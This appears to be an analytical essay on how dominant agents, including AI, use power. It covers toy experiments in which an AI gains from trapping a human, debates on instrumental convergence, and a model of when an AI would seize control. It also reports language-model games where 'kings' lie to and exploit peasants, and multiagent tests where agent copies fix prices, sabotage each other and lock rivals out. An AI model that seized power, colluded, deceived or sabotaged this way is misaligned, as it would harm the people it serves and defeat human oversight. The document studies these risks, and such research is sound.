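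The experimenters also tried goals that were partly related. They gave both agents the same rewards with some probability and otherwise drew the rewards separately, so that probability is also the correlation between the rewards. The correlation in POWER rose from −0.5 to zero only when the correlation between the rewards reached about 0.2. Even then, the conflict had disappeared only on average, and some states could still favour one agent over the other. The figure of 0.2 depends strongly on this way of mixing the rewards.

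Agents that pass through each other can still conflict in this experiment because each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions. When the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards. The goals are statistically unrelated, but they concern the same 81 states. If each agent had cared only about its own position, neither could have affected the other, and the correlation in POWER would have been zero. The experiment therefore assumes that each agent's moves can affect the other's rewards, and shows what can follow from that. It doesn't show that two agents who care about different things will get in each other's way.

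### A maze where one agent can trap the other

In a follow-up, Harris moved the agents to a maze with 31 cells (961 joint states) and considered only unrelated rewards. The agents' POWER was again negatively correlated. He then added physical contact by forbidding them to occupy the same cell, which left 930 joint states.

The effect depended on how far ahead the agents planned. Short-sighted agents both lost options when they stood next to each other, so they shared an interest in keeping apart. This made the conflict milder, though the correlation was still negative.

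Far-sighted agents conflicted more sharply. The AI had its highest POWER in states where it could trap the human in the maze's dead-end corridor. In the earlier experiment, the human's position had hardly affected the AI, but now the AI gained from being able to restrict the human's movements. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as Harris made the agents more far-sighted.

The result is a small example of how an indifferent agent can behave like a hostile one. Trapping the human was useful for many of the goals the AI might have had, even though no reward function in the experiment was designed to make the AI want the human trapped. An agent that cared only about the next few steps would not have had this reason to trap the human.

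These results are early and come from toy models. Harris calls them anecdotal existence proofs, far short of a comprehensive study. He published only a handful of the hundreds of experiments he ran. In all the published ones the AI started with random behaviour, though early tests suggested that the starting behaviour made a considerable difference.

The model also assumes that the AI learns with full knowledge of how the human will act, while the human never considers that the AI might become capable. With less information, even agents with identical goals might conflict, which the model can't represent. For example, if two builders want the same house but neither can be sure of the other's plans, each might stockpile bricks in case the other gets it wrong.

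The frozen human also cannot learn, resist or form an alliance, so the model fits a world where the AI is already dominant better than it fits the period before. Even in that world, people might change their habits to suit the AI, and the human's POWER might then fall less.

Finally, correlation is a poor measure of how well two agents' goals agree. Suppose there are 100 states, and the human and the AI value 99 of them identically, from 0.01 up to 0.99. The AI values the last state at 1 and the human values it at 0. The correlation between their rewards is 0.94, yet a dominant AI would choose the state the human likes least. When one agent can choose the outcome, agreement about most states matters much less than agreement about that agent's favourite.

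### When agents choose more power

In Harris's experiments, the AI is dominant from the start. Much of the literature on AI instead asks whether an AI would try to become dominant. A common argument that it would is the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which agents with very different final goals will find some of the same means useful. Bostrom's examples include survival, resources, better technology and keeping one's present goals.

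*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) tests whether the thesis holds for power. Tarsney models an agent that makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, and ends up with one of a finite number of outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. The wider the range of lotteries an agent can choose from, the more power it has. Tarsney then asks what a "random agent" would do, meaning an agent that maximises its expected utility and cares about something, but we have no idea what.

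If one position offers every lottery that a second position offers and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, so that the agent can always make any outcome it likes a little more probable, the agent is practically certain to choose that position. An agent usually has more power in this sense if it survives, because it can normally do nothing and get much the same lottery as if it had died. Free information can't reduce an agent's power, since the agent can ignore it.

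In practice, however, most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power predicts what a random agent will choose. Suppose an agent is choosing between two positions, and there are 10 possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest.

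An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other nine prefers the first position, because it can always avoid the bad outcome there instead of 11 times out of 12. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance of getting that outcome there is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Neither position gives more power for both agents.

Absolute power is an exception. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could always get its favourite, so no agent of this kind would prefer another position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is more useful for predicting the behaviour of AIs with a good chance of that much power. It may be of little use for predicting the behaviour of AIs in a multipolar world, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

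Tarsney leaves open whether seeking power means disempowering others. Suppose some friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each then has absolute power over the pizza in Tarsney's sense, without taking any from the others. People become at least partly rivals for power when they want different things and won't defer. If one friend insists on olives and another insists on none, they can't both have the power to decide. Tarsney thinks researchers should investigate formally when disempowering others would be useful for most goals.

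### Why useful power may go unpursued

Something can be useful to an agent without being worth the trouble of getting it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue many of his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. A superintelligence might find it easier to gain power, but Gallow warns against assuming that the downsides would be small. What counts as a downside depends on what an agent wants, so we can't know the downsides without knowing something about its desires.

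When Gallow tests random desires in a variety of decisions, he finds that agents are only somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires or give them more choices later. He finds no general bias toward acquiring resources, and he doesn't think having more choices later is the same as having more power in the ordinary sense.

Thorstad separates the thesis into three claims. The weakest is that power would help many agents achieve their goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue enough power to permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeed. Arguments that AI will cause such a catastrophe depend on the strongest claim. Thorstad agrees that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness,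 the law and other people's welfare.

He doesn't think the theorems of Turner and colleagues close this gap. The theorems cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but Turner and colleagues only conjecture that a far-sighted AI would also gather resources at other agents' expense.

Thorstad also questions the method of counting reward functions. He imagines offering an AI Dreamland, a place it can never leave, with a huge number of connected states in all of which it harmlessly counts sheep. With enough of these states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. One could object that a sensible AI would value all those states about equally, however many there are, but this objection also weakens the original argument about shutdown, because it makes the number of states a poor guide to what an AI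 will do.

Thorstad also argues, more broadly, that training doesn't assign values at random. A man who could help an old woman cross the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling how much he values each of these acts would make him a criminal, but that doesn't make him likely to be one. Thorstad expects capable AI systems to learn values that are imperfect but far from random. As evidence, he reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it does when it has a task and the means to finish it.

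The critics have shown that nobody can deduce an AI's behaviour just from the fact that power is useful. This leaves open whether AIs will seek power, and Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments for expecting them to do so fail. Tarsney adds that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

### What changes once an agent is dominant

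The convergence claim doesn't require a theory of why agents seek power, because it begins with an agent that already has it. Gallow's reasons for not trying to become a billionaire are the time it would take and the risk of failure. Neither applies to someone who is already a billionaire, who only has to decide how to spend the money. Similarly, A is already stronger than B and C combined, so it doesn't have to risk anything to gain that advantage. The claim depends on whether A can get more of what it wants by using its strength.

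Thorstad's reason for not robbing a bank is different, because it is part of what he wants and would still apply if he were certain to get away with it. If he were dominant, the money would stay in the bank, as he prefers. A scruple like this can therefore protect other people and still fit the claim that the world tends toward the dominant agent's preferences.

If we know what a dominant agent wants, we can test reach by asking whether its goals involve things that others use. We don't need to assume its goals were drawn at random. If we don't know what it wants, we need the weakest of Thorstad's three claims, which, applied to resources, is that land, energy and other people's labour would help with many different goals. This makes reach likely, but we can't infer from it how much the agent will take, and the agent may have reasons to leave others a share. We don't need the strongest claim,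 about catastrophe, because the convergence claim doesn't imply that the result is good or bad.

Instrumental convergence also affects whether dominance lasts. Giving up nearly absolute power would be a bad choice for most of Tarsney's random agents, and Gallow's agents are somewhat inclined to preserve their present desires. An agent that wants other people to decide for themselves is an exception, because it might give up power to get what it wants.

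However, dominance over people doesn't give A complete control over outcomes. A can defeat B and C but can't stop a frost from killing the barley. So A may still want more land, tools and workers, and how many more depends on how hard A is to please. A few good fields may be enough if A would be content with almost any harvest, but if A is trying to breed one perfect strain of barley and has no idea where it will grow, every field on the island is worth trying.

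## What weaker parties keep: bargaining, trade and restraint

Suppose A has a use for every field on the island and could beat B and C together. In the jungle model, A would take all 100 fields, because the model assumes that taking uses up nothing. If A would lose something by seizing the fields, or if B and C have something to offer, A may do better by leaving them a share. Bargaining can therefore change how much B and C keep. It doesn't by itself break the use condition, since A is still using its power when B and C accept a deal only because A could take everything anyway.

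### A bargain with someone who could take everything

Suppose that A would lose the equivalent of 10 fields in broken tools and trampled crops if it seized all 100 fields. Each side's disagreement point is what it gets if bargaining fails, which here is 90 for A and 0 for B and C together. An agreement saves the 10 that a fight would waste. If the two sides split that saving equally, A ends up with 95 fields and B and C with 5.

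| Cost of seizure to A | A keeps | B and C keep |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 5 |
| 4 | 98 | 2 |
| 1 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |

Bargaining theory often assumes an equal split, but this probably overstates what the weaker side gets. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can keep nearly all 100 fields. B and C together can never get more than 10, because A would rather fight than accept less than 90.

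Needing food badly doesn't raise B and C's share and may even lower it, because people who would starve without a deal will accept a worse one. Their share rises if they can reduce what A would gain from seizure, even if they are certain to lose. If they could burn crops worth another 20 fields while losing, A's disagreement point would fall to 70, and an equal split of the saving would leave B and C with 15 fields.

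### Promises that nobody can enforce

Five fields are worth having only if A lets B and C keep them. The economist Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) examines this problem. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. If this were true of politics, rulers and subjects would always find the deal that avoids waste. Acemoglu objects that courts enforce ordinary contracts, but a ruler controls the courts, so nobody can hold the ruler to a promise.

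Paying the ruler to step down has the same problem. If the subjects pay first, the ruler can take the money and stay. If the ruler leaves first, the subjects no longer have a reason to pay.

In the island example, suppose A promises B and C their 5 fields, then uses the peace to build a road to their end. A would now lose the equivalent of only 2 fields by seizing their land, so A offers them 1. B and C could have foreseen this, and they might have fought while they still had a chance.

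This can make war rational. Suppose B and C would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year. The winner would hold everything for ten years, but the damage would cut the island's yearly harvest from 100 units to 90. Fighting would therefore give B and C an average of 0.3 × 90 × 10 = 270 units. If they wait, A will be strong enough to limit them to 5 units a year from next year. Even if A gave them this year's whole harvest, they would get only 100 + 9 × 5 = 145 units over the ten years, so they fight.

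Everyone would have been better off if A had promised B and C 30 units a year and kept the promise. B and C would get 300 units over the ten years, and A would get 700 instead of the 630 it can expect from war. But B and C can't rely on the promise, because A could break it next year. This kind of conflict is most likely while a gap in power is still growing, since the weaker side loses little by waiting when the gap is stable.

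*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves. This was true even when only some players could make commitments, and even when committing meant transferring political power from one player to another. However, the experimenters could enforce those commitments, and a dominant agent has no one above it to enforce its own.

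Rulers can sometimes make their promises believable by giving up power. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that this happened in England after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained firm control over taxes and the king could no longer easily cheat his lenders. The government's debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years because people were willing to lend. Later historians have questioned how much of the change came from the new limits on the king. If North and Weingast were right, the king could borrow more because Parliament could stop him from defaulting, which also means he was no longer dominant.

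### A ruler who stays to collect taxes

A ruler may keep a promise without enforcement if breaking it would reduce his own income. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson compared two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit robs a village and moves on, so he has no reason to leave anything behind. A stationary bandit stays, keeps other thieves out and robs the same people every year, which amounts to taxing them. He leaves them enough to make work worthwhile, because he will take a share of what they produce.

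Suppose B and C work less as A's tax rises, so that the yearly harvest falls by one unit for each percentage point of tax, from 100 units with no tax to nothing at 100 percent. At a tax rate of t, A collects 100 × t × (1 − t) units. A collects the most at 50 percent, when the harvest is 50 units and A takes 25, leaving 25 for B and C. At 90 percent, the harvest falls to 10 units and A collects only 9.

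A stationary bandit also has a reason to improve the land. If repairing a water channel takes 8 units and adds 20 units to the harvest, A's half of the increase is 10 units, so A provides the 8. Olson used this idea to explain why people might prefer a settled tyrant to a series of raiders. His example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s whose army suppressed roving bandits. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

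A gains from this restraint only if it expects to stay in power. It could instead seize the whole harvest of 50 units this year, but B and C would then stop planting. If s is A's chance of keeping power from each year to the next, the expected total from taxing is 25/(1 − s) units, which is more than 50 only if s is above one half. A ruler who expects to fall soon may therefore treat subjects worse than a secure ruler does.

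A ruler's security also protects people only while the ruler needs them to produce. Suppose machines could farm all 100 fields and give A 20 units a year after upkeep. A does better by taxing B and C, who bring in 25. If the machines improve until they yield 30, A does better by clearing B and C off the land, even though they work as well as before. Advanced AI could have this effect on a whole economy if it replaced human labour, and the ruler's security would then no longer protect people.

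Rulers who don't need their subjects' labour differ widely in what they leave them. Oil states show this, because a government can sell oil without needing most of its people to work. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family has grown rich from oil while much of the population has remained poor. In Kuwait and Qatar, rulers have given citizens free health care, housing subsidies and secure public jobs. These states are only a partial test of how a dominant power would behave, since each government still needs loyal soldiers and protection from stronger states.

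### Trade between people who want different things

B and C may keep more if A wants different things than they do. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives an example. Most people might be almost fully satisfied if the Milky Way became a pleasant place to live, while a small group of utilitarians might care mainly about the total amount of happiness, wherever it is. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want.

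Suppose A values each of the 60 fields near the spring at 1 and each of the 40 fields near the cliff at 0.1, while B and C value every field at 1. The whole island is worth 64 to A. If A would lose 10 in seizing it, A gets 54 by force. But if A takes the spring fields and leaves the cliff fields, A gets 60 without a fight, and B and C get 40. When A valued every field equally, the same loss from seizure protected only 5 for B and C.

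The protection still depends on A losing something when it seizes land. If A lost nothing, it would compare 64 with 60 and take the whole island, even though the cliff fields matter far more to B and C. B and C would then need to offer something A couldn't take by force. Suppose C knows how to breed a barley that would add 6 to the value of A's spring fields, and A can't make C reveal the secret. A would gain by trading all the cliff fields, which are worth only 4 to A, for the secret.

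MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that groups in a technologically advanced society will still have many reasons to trade. Some may care more than others about having resources nearby or getting them soon. Two groups can also share the same resources. If one values bliss and the other values wisdom, for example, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Superintelligent AI could negotiate such deals quickly and perhaps write contracts that nobody could break. On the island, though, A would have to accept such a contract before becoming powerful enough to override whoever enforced it.

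Trade achieves much less when both sides always want more of the same thing. Two groups that want every available resource for different, very specific purposes may have no better option than for each to use its own share. Similar values can even make trade harder. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, two people both value worship but worship different gods. Each could gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other, because no single act of worship would satisfy both.

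Bargains can become harder to strike as people grow richer. Suppose A values x fields kept for its own comfort at 10√x in total, and each field devoted to some cause at 1. A keeps the first 25 fields for comfort, because up to that point another field of comfort is worth more than 1, and gives every further field to the cause. With 100 fields, A gives 75 to the cause, and it would give all of the next hundred too. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with wants like these might be easy to satisfy in a bargain struck now and much harder once they are rich. B and C do well if the cause is other people's welfare, but the desires that keep growing with wealth need not be kind ones.

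Threats can also make bargaining worse for the weaker side. Suppose A threatens to foul the water where B and C fish. If A did this, B and C would lose the equivalent of 8 fields and A would lose 2. If bargaining failed, A would seize the island and carry out the threat, so the disagreement point would become 88 for A and −8 for B and C. An equal split of the saving would then give A 98 fields and leave B and C with 2 instead of 5. The threat works only if B and C believe that A would accept the loss of 2 just to hurt them.

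In that example, nobody fouls the water. If people do carry out threats, the damage may be large even when they use few resources. *Better Futures*, the Forethought series that contains the essay, calculates the effect of spending 1 percent of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats. The value of the future falls by 2 percentage points if bad outcomes count as much as equally large good ones, but the future is worse than nothing if they count 100 times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not looked deeply into threats, and they doubt that a legal system could reliably prevent them.

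They also list concentrated power among the things that could stop trade from leading to a very good future, since only people with some power get to bargain. Any bargain depends on how much power each side has and on what would happen without a deal. If one agent is dominant and doesn't need an agreement, the others may have nothing to offer it, even in exchange for wishes that would take few resources to satisfy.

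### An AI that is nearly certain to succeed

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines when an AI would choose to seize power. He considers AIs that plan and that care about results far enough in the future that they would have time to use the power they gain.

Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company and might think she has an even chance of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present job (satisfaction), how much she wants the money given that she would have to live on the run afterwards (ambition), how much she objects to lying and stealing (inhibition), and how much she fears being caught (failure aversion).

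Inhibition is the one element missing from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's rule for when a leader attacks. If I stands for how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do along the way, it tries to take over when

pV + (1 − p)F − I > N.

Suppose success (V) is worth 100 to the AI, failure (F) 0 and leaving things alone (N) 80, and the deception an attempt requires makes it worth 10 less to the AI. The AI then makes the attempt only if its chance of success (p) is above 90 percent. With a method it doesn't object to, the threshold falls to 80 percent.

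Now suppose the AI is nearly certain to succeed and has many ways to do it. The risk of failure hardly matters, because p is close to 1. Inhibitions about particular methods also matter much less, because the AI can probably find a method that avoids them. The rule is then close to V > N, so the AI takes over if it prefers control to the best alternative even slightly, which requires only a very weak form of instrumental convergence. Raising the value of peace from 80 to 95 would have deterred an AI with a 90 percent chance of success, but it doesn't deter one that is sure to win.

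An AI that objected to taking power from people against their will, by any method, couldn't avoid that objection by choosing a cleverer method. So people have to rely more on the AI's values to restrain it as its chance of successfully taking power rises. Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes an AI's values, from option control, which shapes what it is able to do. He observes that people normally rely on both. To prevent theft, for example, parents teach children that stealing is wrong, and shops lock their doors.

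Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligent AI would have an easy path to power if progress were very fast. Slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and some would have spent a long time improving security. Relying on them is also risky, because they could join an attempt to take power or all stop working for people at the same time.

An AI that took control might still leave something to others. If it could use the energy of a million stars, leaving one to people would take only a millionth of its resources, so it might do so even if it cared about them only slightly. An AI that didn't care about people at all and always wanted more, such as one built to make paperclips, would keep that star too. Sparing people would also take a larger share of the AI's resources at first, when it had only the Earth's to work with. The AI could later take back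 whatever it gave them.

### Kings and peasants in a game between language models

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested what language models do when one has more power than the others. Four copies of the same model share a pool worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each can take up to $30 per round, in multiples of $3. Whatever remains doubles before the next round, up to a limit of $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In each round, a copy earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool.

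The game has four versions:

- All four agents have equal power and choose at the same time.
- A "boss" moves last, after seeing what three "workers" took, but has the same $30 limit.
- A "king" moves last and can take everything that three "peasants" have left.
- A king with the same powers also tells the peasants how large the pool is, and can lie.

Even a completely selfish king should usually be patient, as Olson argued of the stationary bandit. Suppose the peasants take $12 each in every round, leaving $84. If the king takes all of it, he earns $28 and the game ends. If he takes $24, the remaining $60 doubles and refills the pool. He then earns $23 a round, and $281 in total if he takes everything in the last round.

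Borah measured how equally the agents' earnings were spread, using an index that is 1 when all four earn the same. Compared with having no leader, the index fell on average by 4.1 percent with a boss, 11.0 percent with a king who couldn't lie, and 20.5 percent with a king who could. The 11.0 percent comes from the results table and matches the individual models' scores, though the paper's text gives 10.2 percent. These averages cover six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and Llama-3.3-70B). With five more models included, the index fell by 4.3, 14.6 and 28.6 percent, respectively.

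The models differed greatly in how much they took. When the king could lie, GPT-4o-mini took an average of 95.5 percent of what the peasants left in each round, and o3 took 20.5 percent. Among the five added models, Mistral-Large-3, Grok-4.1 and Gemma-3-27B took all of it, while DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 30 percent. The six models in the main comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones, so these percentages are a poor guide to how the newest models would play.

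Equality is also a poor measure of what the weaker agents kept. With o4-mini, introducing a king cut the group's total earnings from $611 to $54, but the equality index fell only from 0.978 to 0.930 because all the agents lost most of their earnings.

Some kings harmed themselves as well. Four copies of GPT-4o-mini with equal power earned $1,032 in total, or $258 each. With a king, the whole group earned $42, so the king got less than a sixth of what each member had earned without one. In a separate test, all six models correctly preferred a sustainable strategy to taking the maximum at once in at least 92 percent of questions. So GPT-4o-mini understood the rules well enough to recognise the better plan, but still didn't follow it in the game.

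GPT-4o's king came much closer to the patient strategy. When it couldn't lie, it kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. In the runs Borah examined closely, it took about $15 in round 11 and about $75 in round 12, explaining that there was no longer any need to think about regeneration. Its earlier restraint therefore depended at least partly on having another round to come, though someone who watched only the first 11 rounds might have mistaken it for generosity.

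The pool lasted longer when the leader had fewer options. Across the six models, it lasted an average of 11.5 rounds with equal agents, 8.2 with a boss and 4.5 with a king. GPT-5 sustained the pool for all 12 rounds as a boss but for fewer than 4 as a king. Being able to lie increased the king's share, but if it shortened the pool's life, the effect was too small for Borah to detect reliably. Kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 announcements, and in five of the six models they understated the pool, which gave the peasants a reason to take less.

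To test whether the word "king" had prompted the models to act like greedy kings in stories, Borah replaced the labels with neutral ones for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Their behaviour hardly changed. The game is still far from a real struggle for power, because the experimenter gave the king his powers and the peasants couldn't talk to each other, hide anything or form an alliance. There were also only five runs of each version per model. In these runs, the models' restraint varied and a change in the rules could remove it, but we can't infer from this how an AI with long-term goals of its own would treat people it could overpower.

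Borah adapted the game from an experiment with people by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker (2011). Each group played only once, so a selfish king had no future round to protect and should have taken everything. In 19 groups where the pool belonged to everyone from the start, kings took an average of $18.16. In another 19 groups, the choices had the same payoffs, but each player started with private money and decided how much to put into the pool. Kings in those groups took an average of 63 cents.

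## Groups that act as one, and how they split

In most of the examples so far, the dominant power has been a single agent. It could equally be a group, such as an army, a ruling party or thousands of copies of an AI system. In that case, the claim that the world tends toward its preferences also depends on the group's unity.

A group has unity if its members make the choices that a single agent with one ranking of the outcomes at stake would make. They may do so because they all rank those outcomes the same way, or because something binds them to a common plan despite their disagreement, such as a contract that a court will enforce. Members can still disagree about anything that isn't at stake. If A had a brother who also wanted barley by the spring, the two could argue every night about other matters and still act as one on what to plant.

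Agents with similar characters can still rank states differently. Suppose A has an identical twin, and each twin wants all 100 fields for himself. Both would describe their goal in the same words, but each ranks lowest the state that the other ranks highest.

### Agreeing to win and agreeing on what comes next

Many coalitions agree on little besides gaining power. In 1978 and 1979, followers of Ayatollah Khomeini, liberals and communists all worked to overthrow the shah of Iran. Khomeini wanted clerics to rule, the liberals wanted a constitutional republic and the communists wanted socialism. The liberal prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, resigned within nine months of the revolution. The communist Tudeh party kept supporting the clerics against the liberals until 1983, when the government arrested its leaders and banned the party.

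Knowing only what the whole coalition against the shah wanted in 1978, an observer could have predicted that he would lose his throne if it won. Predicting what Iran would look like in 1985 also required knowing which faction would prevail over the others. A useful test of a coalition is to ask what each member would do if it held all the power alone. If the answers differ on the matters at stake, the group needs something besides agreement to hold it together after it wins.

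### One ranking made from several

A group whose members have different goals could still act on one ranking if it settled how much each member's goals should count. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 what such a ranking must look like. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, describe his result: under certain conditions, a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities can represent the preferences of the whole society. For a group of two, B and C, this means

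U_group = w_B × U_B + w_C × U_C,

where U_B and U_C measure how much B and C like an outcome, and the weights w_B and w_C set how much each of them counts.

The theorem assumes that each member, and the group as a whole, ranks risky options by expected utility. This means a person prefers one lottery over outcomes to another exactly when the first gives a higher expected value of that person's utility (Pivato, *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*). The theorem also assumes that if every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. For every weight to be positive, the group must also prefer an option that some members prefer and nobody opposes.

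The group must be indifferent whenever all its members are, so its utility can depend only on theirs. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each member the average of its utilities for those outcomes, and it must do the same for the group. The rule that turns the members' utilities into the group's must therefore preserve averages, which makes it a weighted sum, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

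Suppose B and C hold 40 fields together. B wants cabbages and C wants tobacco, and the group gives B's utility a weight of 0.6 and C's a weight of 0.4. If each gets one unit of utility from every field of the crop they like, the group does best by planting all 40 fields with cabbages. If each extra field matters less than the one before, so that x fields of the preferred crop are worth √x, the group does best by planting about 28 fields with cabbages and 12 with tobacco. In both cases, someone watching the fields could treat B and C as one farmer with one set of tastes.

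Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying all of B's utilities by ten wouldn't change B's choices, but it would make those utilities count ten times as much in the sum. The group therefore needs a way to compare one member's gains with another's, or it must bargain over the weights, in which case the stronger members will probably get larger ones.

The members must also agree about probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) credits Philippe Mongin with showing in 1995 that Harsanyi's result fails when their probabilities differ. Mongin attributed the failure to what he called spurious unanimity, in which people with different goals and different beliefs happen to favour the same action.

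For example, B and C could share their 40 fields equally, or they could fight a duel that would ruin 4 fields and give the winner the other 36. Each thinks he has an 80 percent chance of winning, so each expects about 29 fields from the duel and prefers it to a certain 20. They can't both be right about their chances. With any shared odds, their expected holdings from the duel would add up to 36 fields instead of 40. A group that always follows its members' unanimous wishes would choose the duel, while a group that maximises the sum of their utilities, using one set of odds, would share the fields.

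A group that agrees on weights and odds may still split. When the group plants only cabbages, C gets nothing and would do better by leaving with a few fields of his own. Harsanyi described what a consistent group would want without needing to explain why each member would go along with it.

### Coalitions that hold because smaller ones would not

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model groups whose members cannot make binding promises. Each person has a fixed amount of power, and any set of people with more than half of a group's power can permanently expel the rest. Those who remain share the spoils, in the simplest case in proportion to their power. A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller self-enforcing coalition inside it is strong enough to expel everyone else.

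Suppose a junta consists of three generals with 3, 4 and 5 regiments. Any two have more than half of the 12 regiments, so they could expel the third. But once only two are left, the stronger has more than half of the remaining regiments and expels the weaker. The general with 3 regiments therefore refuses to plot with either of the others, because he would be expelled next. The general with 4 refuses to plot with the general with 5 for the same reason. Every possible pair includes a general who refuses, so all three stay.

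Now a fourth general arrives with 10 regiments. The first three have 12 between them, which is more than half of 22, and they already know their alliance is stable, so they expel him. He could try to break them up by offering one of them an alliance, but he would have a majority in any group with one or two of the others, and none of them can trust him not to use it against them.

With 13 of the 25 regiments, the general has more than half, so he is dominant and expels the other three. With 12, neither side has more than half and everyone stays. With 10, he has twice as many as his nearest rival but ends up with nothing, whereas in the jungle model he would have chosen first. States that balance against a leader face a similar calculation.

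The arrival of a weak newcomer can also lead a coalition to expel its strongest member. If the fourth general has only 2 regiments, he and the generals with 3 and 4 hold 9 of the 14 and form a self-enforcing trio. They expel the general with 5 because each of them then gets a larger share of the spoils than in any other stable group.

Stricter rules for expulsion don't necessarily make a coalition safer. Suppose three generals have 3, 4 and 5 regiments, and expelling one of them takes a simple majority of the regiments. No two will expel the third, because the stronger of the pair could then expel the weaker. If expulsion instead takes more than two thirds, the generals with 4 and 5 can trust each other, since 5 of their 9 regiments is too few for the stronger to expel the weaker. Together they have 9 of the 12 regiments, so they expel the general with 3.

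Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin also work out what happens when everyone has nearly the same power and a majority can expel the rest. Two people can't stay together, because the slightly stronger one can expel the other. Three can, for the reason above. Groups of four, five or six each contain a trio that can expel the others. A group of seven is stable because no trio has a majority, and any larger subgroup that does would fall apart later. The next stable size is 15. These numbers depend on everyone reasoning perfectly through a long series of betrayals, so there is little reason to expect real juntas to have exactly seven members.

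A self-enforcing coalition stays united only while the balance of power among its members lasts. The members still want different things, and the world moves toward a division of the gains that none of them would have chosen alone. Suppose three generals with 3, 4 and 5 regiments rule a country together. If the general with 3 regiments dies, the general with 5 expels the general with 4, and the country then moves toward what the remaining general wants, even though no one's preferences have changed.

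The Soviet leadership after Lenin's stroke in 1923 shows how hard this is to test. Stalin, Zinoviev and Kamenev allied against Trotsky, who lost his post as head of the army in January 1925. By the end of that year Stalin had turned on Zinoviev and Kamenev with Bukharin's help, and in 1929 he forced Bukharin out of the leadership. This fits the model if Stalin's power was growing all along through his control of party appointments. Or his partners may have misjudged him. Nobody measured each man's power independently, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

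*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) lists the breakdown of a regime's support coalition, along with palace coups, as an internal threat to its rule.

### Copies of one AI model

The generals expel one another because each wants the spoils for himself. If they all wanted the same policy and cared about nothing else, the general with 5 regiments would gain nothing by removing the general with 4.

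Copies of one AI model could be closer to that case than any group of people. They come from the same training, so they may value the same outcomes, and they tend to respond alike to the same situation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time gave their separate versions of the code the same name. It also describes one in which three to eight agents ran competing shops, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't talk, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

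Agents can act alike without cooperating, though. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray. The agents could communicate, and they all settled on the same strategy. They then betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards.

An experiment with conflicting instructions separates shared origin from shared goals more clearly. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours to work out what was happening and decide how to respond.

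In Anthropic's tests, which ran 120 trials for each model, copies of every model soon assumed that the other copies were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Some trials ended when one copy locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. In others, the copies discovered that their instructions conflicted, agreed to a truce and asked for a human to step in. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of trials ended in a truce, while most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Even so, copies of the Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

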